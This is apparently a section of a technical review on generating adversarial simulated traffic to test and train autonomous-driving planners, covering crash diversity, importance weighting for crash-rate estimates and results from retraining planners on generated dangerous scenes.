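Simulated attacks on a driving system can be made harder and still be avoidable. Zeng and colleagues made the vehicle ahead brake more severely in 64 scenes and kept only results in which the tested car could still avoid a crash. Flow Planner, a learned planner, failed in 42% of these, compared with 13% of the milder versions.

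Such tests can also change which planner looks safer. Pal and colleagues compared two planners in 25 scenes, first without an attacker and then with one that cut in and braked. The planner that scored higher without the attacker fell from 84.7 to 54.0 out of 100, while the other fell from 80.5 to 67.3. The researchers tested only 25 scenes and picked them by hand, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. In the cut-in and braking tests, neither planner tried to steer around the danger.

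### Many kinds of danger or many copies of one

The formula above predicts that strong guidance will narrow the range of crashes. If two kinds of crash are equally common without guidance and one has a cost 1 lower than the other, the lower-cost kind becomes 2.7 times as common as the other at s = 1 and 20 times as common at s = 3. A simulator can therefore produce far more crashes while some kinds make up almost none of them.

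Several results fit this concern. Seyam and colleagues observe that optimizing a single attack tends to find the same failure repeatedly. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) tested an older method that lacked detailed guidance on crash type and often produced common, safer driving instead. For example, when the attacking car was supposed to overtake and brake sharply, it simply drove on. *CrashDiffuser* (2026), which guides a diffusion model toward a requested point of impact, found that hitting the right part of the car was harder than causing a crash.

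None of these comparisons both varies guidance strength and counts the kinds of crash that result. Phoolari and colleagues varied strength but did not measure variety. Peng and colleagues compared weak, medium and strong attacks, and the spread of end positions grew from 59.5 to 63.6 to 78.4 meters. But the weak attack was a request for a low-speed collision and the strong one was a request for high-speed overtaking, so the maneuver changed along with the strength. Faster cars also travel farther in six seconds, which can increase the spread even if all the crashes are of the same kind.

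Other papers report similar averages. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the impact point and of the impact speed. A standard deviation can give a higher score to a set of crashes that covers less of the car. For example, it is larger for crashes split between the front and rear bumpers than for crashes spread evenly along the whole car.

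Counting distinct types is more informative. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) found 13 types of collision in 1,600 search steps, compared with 11 for a rival method, and was still finding new ones after the rival had stopped. Its method searches through scenarios and does not use guided diffusion. Such counts can also expose repetition. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only 4 were distinct and another 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the tested car.

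Seyam and colleagues force their search to cover different kinds of attack. They divide possible attacks into a grid of 25 cells, by the angle of approach and by how close together in time the two cars reach the point of contact. The search keeps the closest attack found in each cell, so a cut-in does not displace a head-on attack. It found six types of attack, none of which had been specified in advance.

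The mix of attack types depended on the planner under attack. Attacks on the planner DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while attacks on SparseDrive were more varied. Seyam and colleagues attribute the difference to DiffusionDrive's particular weakness. However, for training they kept only the attack from each recorded scene that came closest to the tested car, which could have removed some of the variety that the grid had preserved.

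### Turning simulated crashes into a crash rate

A test with guided traffic can show that a planner fails, but the share of failures is not a crash rate for the road. It depends on how strongly the developer steered the traffic. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each simulated event a weight:

weight = true probability / simulated probability

If an event truly occurs in 1 of 100,000 runs and the steered simulator produces it in 1 of 10, each run with the event gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. Suppose the event appears in 100 of 1,000 runs and the car crashes in 20 of them. The estimated rate of such crashes is 20 × 0.0001/1,000, or 2 in a million runs. Without steering, a tester would need 500,000 runs on average to see one such crash.

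Weighting cannot recover events that the simulator never produces, because there are no samples of them to weight. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states formally that the steered distribution must give some probability to every failure that could really happen.

In practice, giving a type of crash a very small probability in the steered simulator is almost as bad as giving it zero. Suppose two types of crash each have a true rate of 1 in 100,000. The steered simulator produces the first 1 time in 10 and the second 1 time in a million, so each crash of the second type has a weight of 10. A test of 1,000 runs has only a 0.1% chance of including the second type. About 999 tests in 1,000 would give an estimate of about half the true crash rate, and the remaining one would give an estimate about 500 times the true rate. The average of these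 estimates is correct, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly underestimate the danger.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how to calculate the weights of samples from a guided diffusion model. At each denoising step, they divide the probability of the step under ordinary sampling by its probability under guidance. They then multiply these ratios over all the steps to get a sample's weight. During denoising, their method drops samples with low weights and copies those with high ones.

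The method's probability estimates are provably correct on average, even with poor guidance, as long as the guided sampler can produce every outcome the ordinary one can. Poor guidance does make individual estimates less reliable. In tests on a climate model, the method estimated the probabilities of events with odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 between 9 and 1,413 times faster than ordinary sampling. The tests did not include driving.

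This method treats the diffusion model's own probability as the "true" one. If the recordings include too few wrong-way drivers and the model underestimates how common they are, the weighted result will repeat the error. LD-Scene keeps the best of ten candidates and reports no weights, so readers cannot convert its 40.8% into a crash rate from the published figures.

*TeraSim* (2025) makes risky traffic encounters more frequent in simulation and corrects for this when estimating the crash rate. It points out that a fixed list of test scenarios cannot give such a rate, because the list does not reflect how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. But a method that estimates the rate well may not be good at finding new failures. According to *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), importance sampling is poor at finding them when it relies heavily on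 known failures.

### Training on generated danger

Training does not need these weights, because the purpose is to show a planner more danger than it would meet on the road. The planner could learn to avoid crashes by driving too timidly, just as classifiers trained on generated pictures of a rare class caught more cracks but raised more false alarms.

Three studies from October and November 2026 measured both effects. Seyam and colleagues trained each planner on 50 generated scenes mixed with ordinary driving. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) used 100 generated scenes and 100 recorded ones. Both teams placed attackers in recorded street scenes by planning or optimizing their paths rather than using guided sampling. They paired each attack with a safe response for the planner to imitate, and tested the planners on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark of collision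 courses.

| Study and planner | Crashes on NeuroNCAP, before and after | Path error in ordinary driving, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive | 28.0%, 12.2% | 0.61 m, 0.67 m |
| Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive | 37.5%, 19.2% | 0.57 m, 0.58 m |
| Theocharous and colleagues, SparseDrive | 52.7%, 28.2% | 0.61 m, 1.09 m |
| Theocharous and colleagues, UniAD | 66.7%, 65.2% | 1.27 m, 1.25 m |

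In the second study, SparseDrive nearly doubled its path error, which is the distance between the planned path and the one the recorded driver took. A larger error is not always dangerous, since a more cautious path also differs from the recording. But SparseDrive's rate of collisions in ordinary scenes, measured three seconds ahead, also rose from 0.23% to 0.34%.

The two papers report matching path errors for SparseDrive before training but different crash rates, 28.0% in one and 52.7% in the other. The two teams must have run the benchmark differently, so only the changes within each paper are comparable. Crashes fell by about half in both. The result from Theocharous and colleagues may somewhat overstate the improvement, because they chose the version of SparseDrive that had the best closed-loop performance during training.

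Seyam and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which 50 generated scenes were used. For DiffusionDrive, scenes with scripted attackers lowered the crash rate from 37.5% to 34.3%, and scenes without an attacker lowered it to 34.7%. Scenes designed to defeat another planner, SparseDrive, lowered it to 30.8%, while scenes designed to defeat DiffusionDrive itself lowered it to 19.2%. The most useful rare cases were those this planner handled badly. Training agents on situations with high regret is based on the same idea.

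The third study shows that results depend heavily on the response the planner learns to imitate. Zeng and colleagues added generated highway scenes to the training data of the Diffusion Planner model, then tested it on new dangerous scenes and on the same scenes without the attack.

| Added training data | Failures in dangerous scenes | Failures without the attack | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
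| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Original scenes, no attack | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Generated attacks | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Generated attacks, 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |

The last column shows how far the planner drove compared with the recorded driver, in scenes without the attack. Adding the attacks helped a little. Almost the same attacks helped much more when the safe response also kept a 1.5-second gap to the vehicle ahead, but the planner then made slower progress in ordinary traffic. On a separate set of 60 ordinary recordings, neither progress nor the failure rate changed noticeably. Some of the dangerous test scenes came from cases that the planner without added data had failed. This exaggerates the improvement over the first row but does not affect comparisons between the last two rows.

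Much of this evidence comes from companies testing their own methods. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz took part in the work by Seyam and colleagues, and researchers at Huawei in that by Zeng and colleagues. Phoolari and colleagues include staff of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and Pal and colleagues worked at the Swedish firm Zenseact. All four papers report results only from simulation. The closest thing to an outside check is the university study by Theocharous and colleagues. Its different method of generating scenes also roughly halved SparseDrive's crashes but hardly helped UniAD.

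It is harder to judge whether training on some kinds of danger prepares a planner for others. Zeng and colleagues tested on new scenes, but these contained the same kinds of danger as the training scenes, cut-ins and braking vehicles. The results for DiffusionDrive are more encouraging, because its score against oncoming vehicles rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5 even though its training scenes included almost no head-on attacks. All the attackers in these three training sets were vehicles, so the experiments don't show how the planners would respond to a pedestrian lying on an unlit road.
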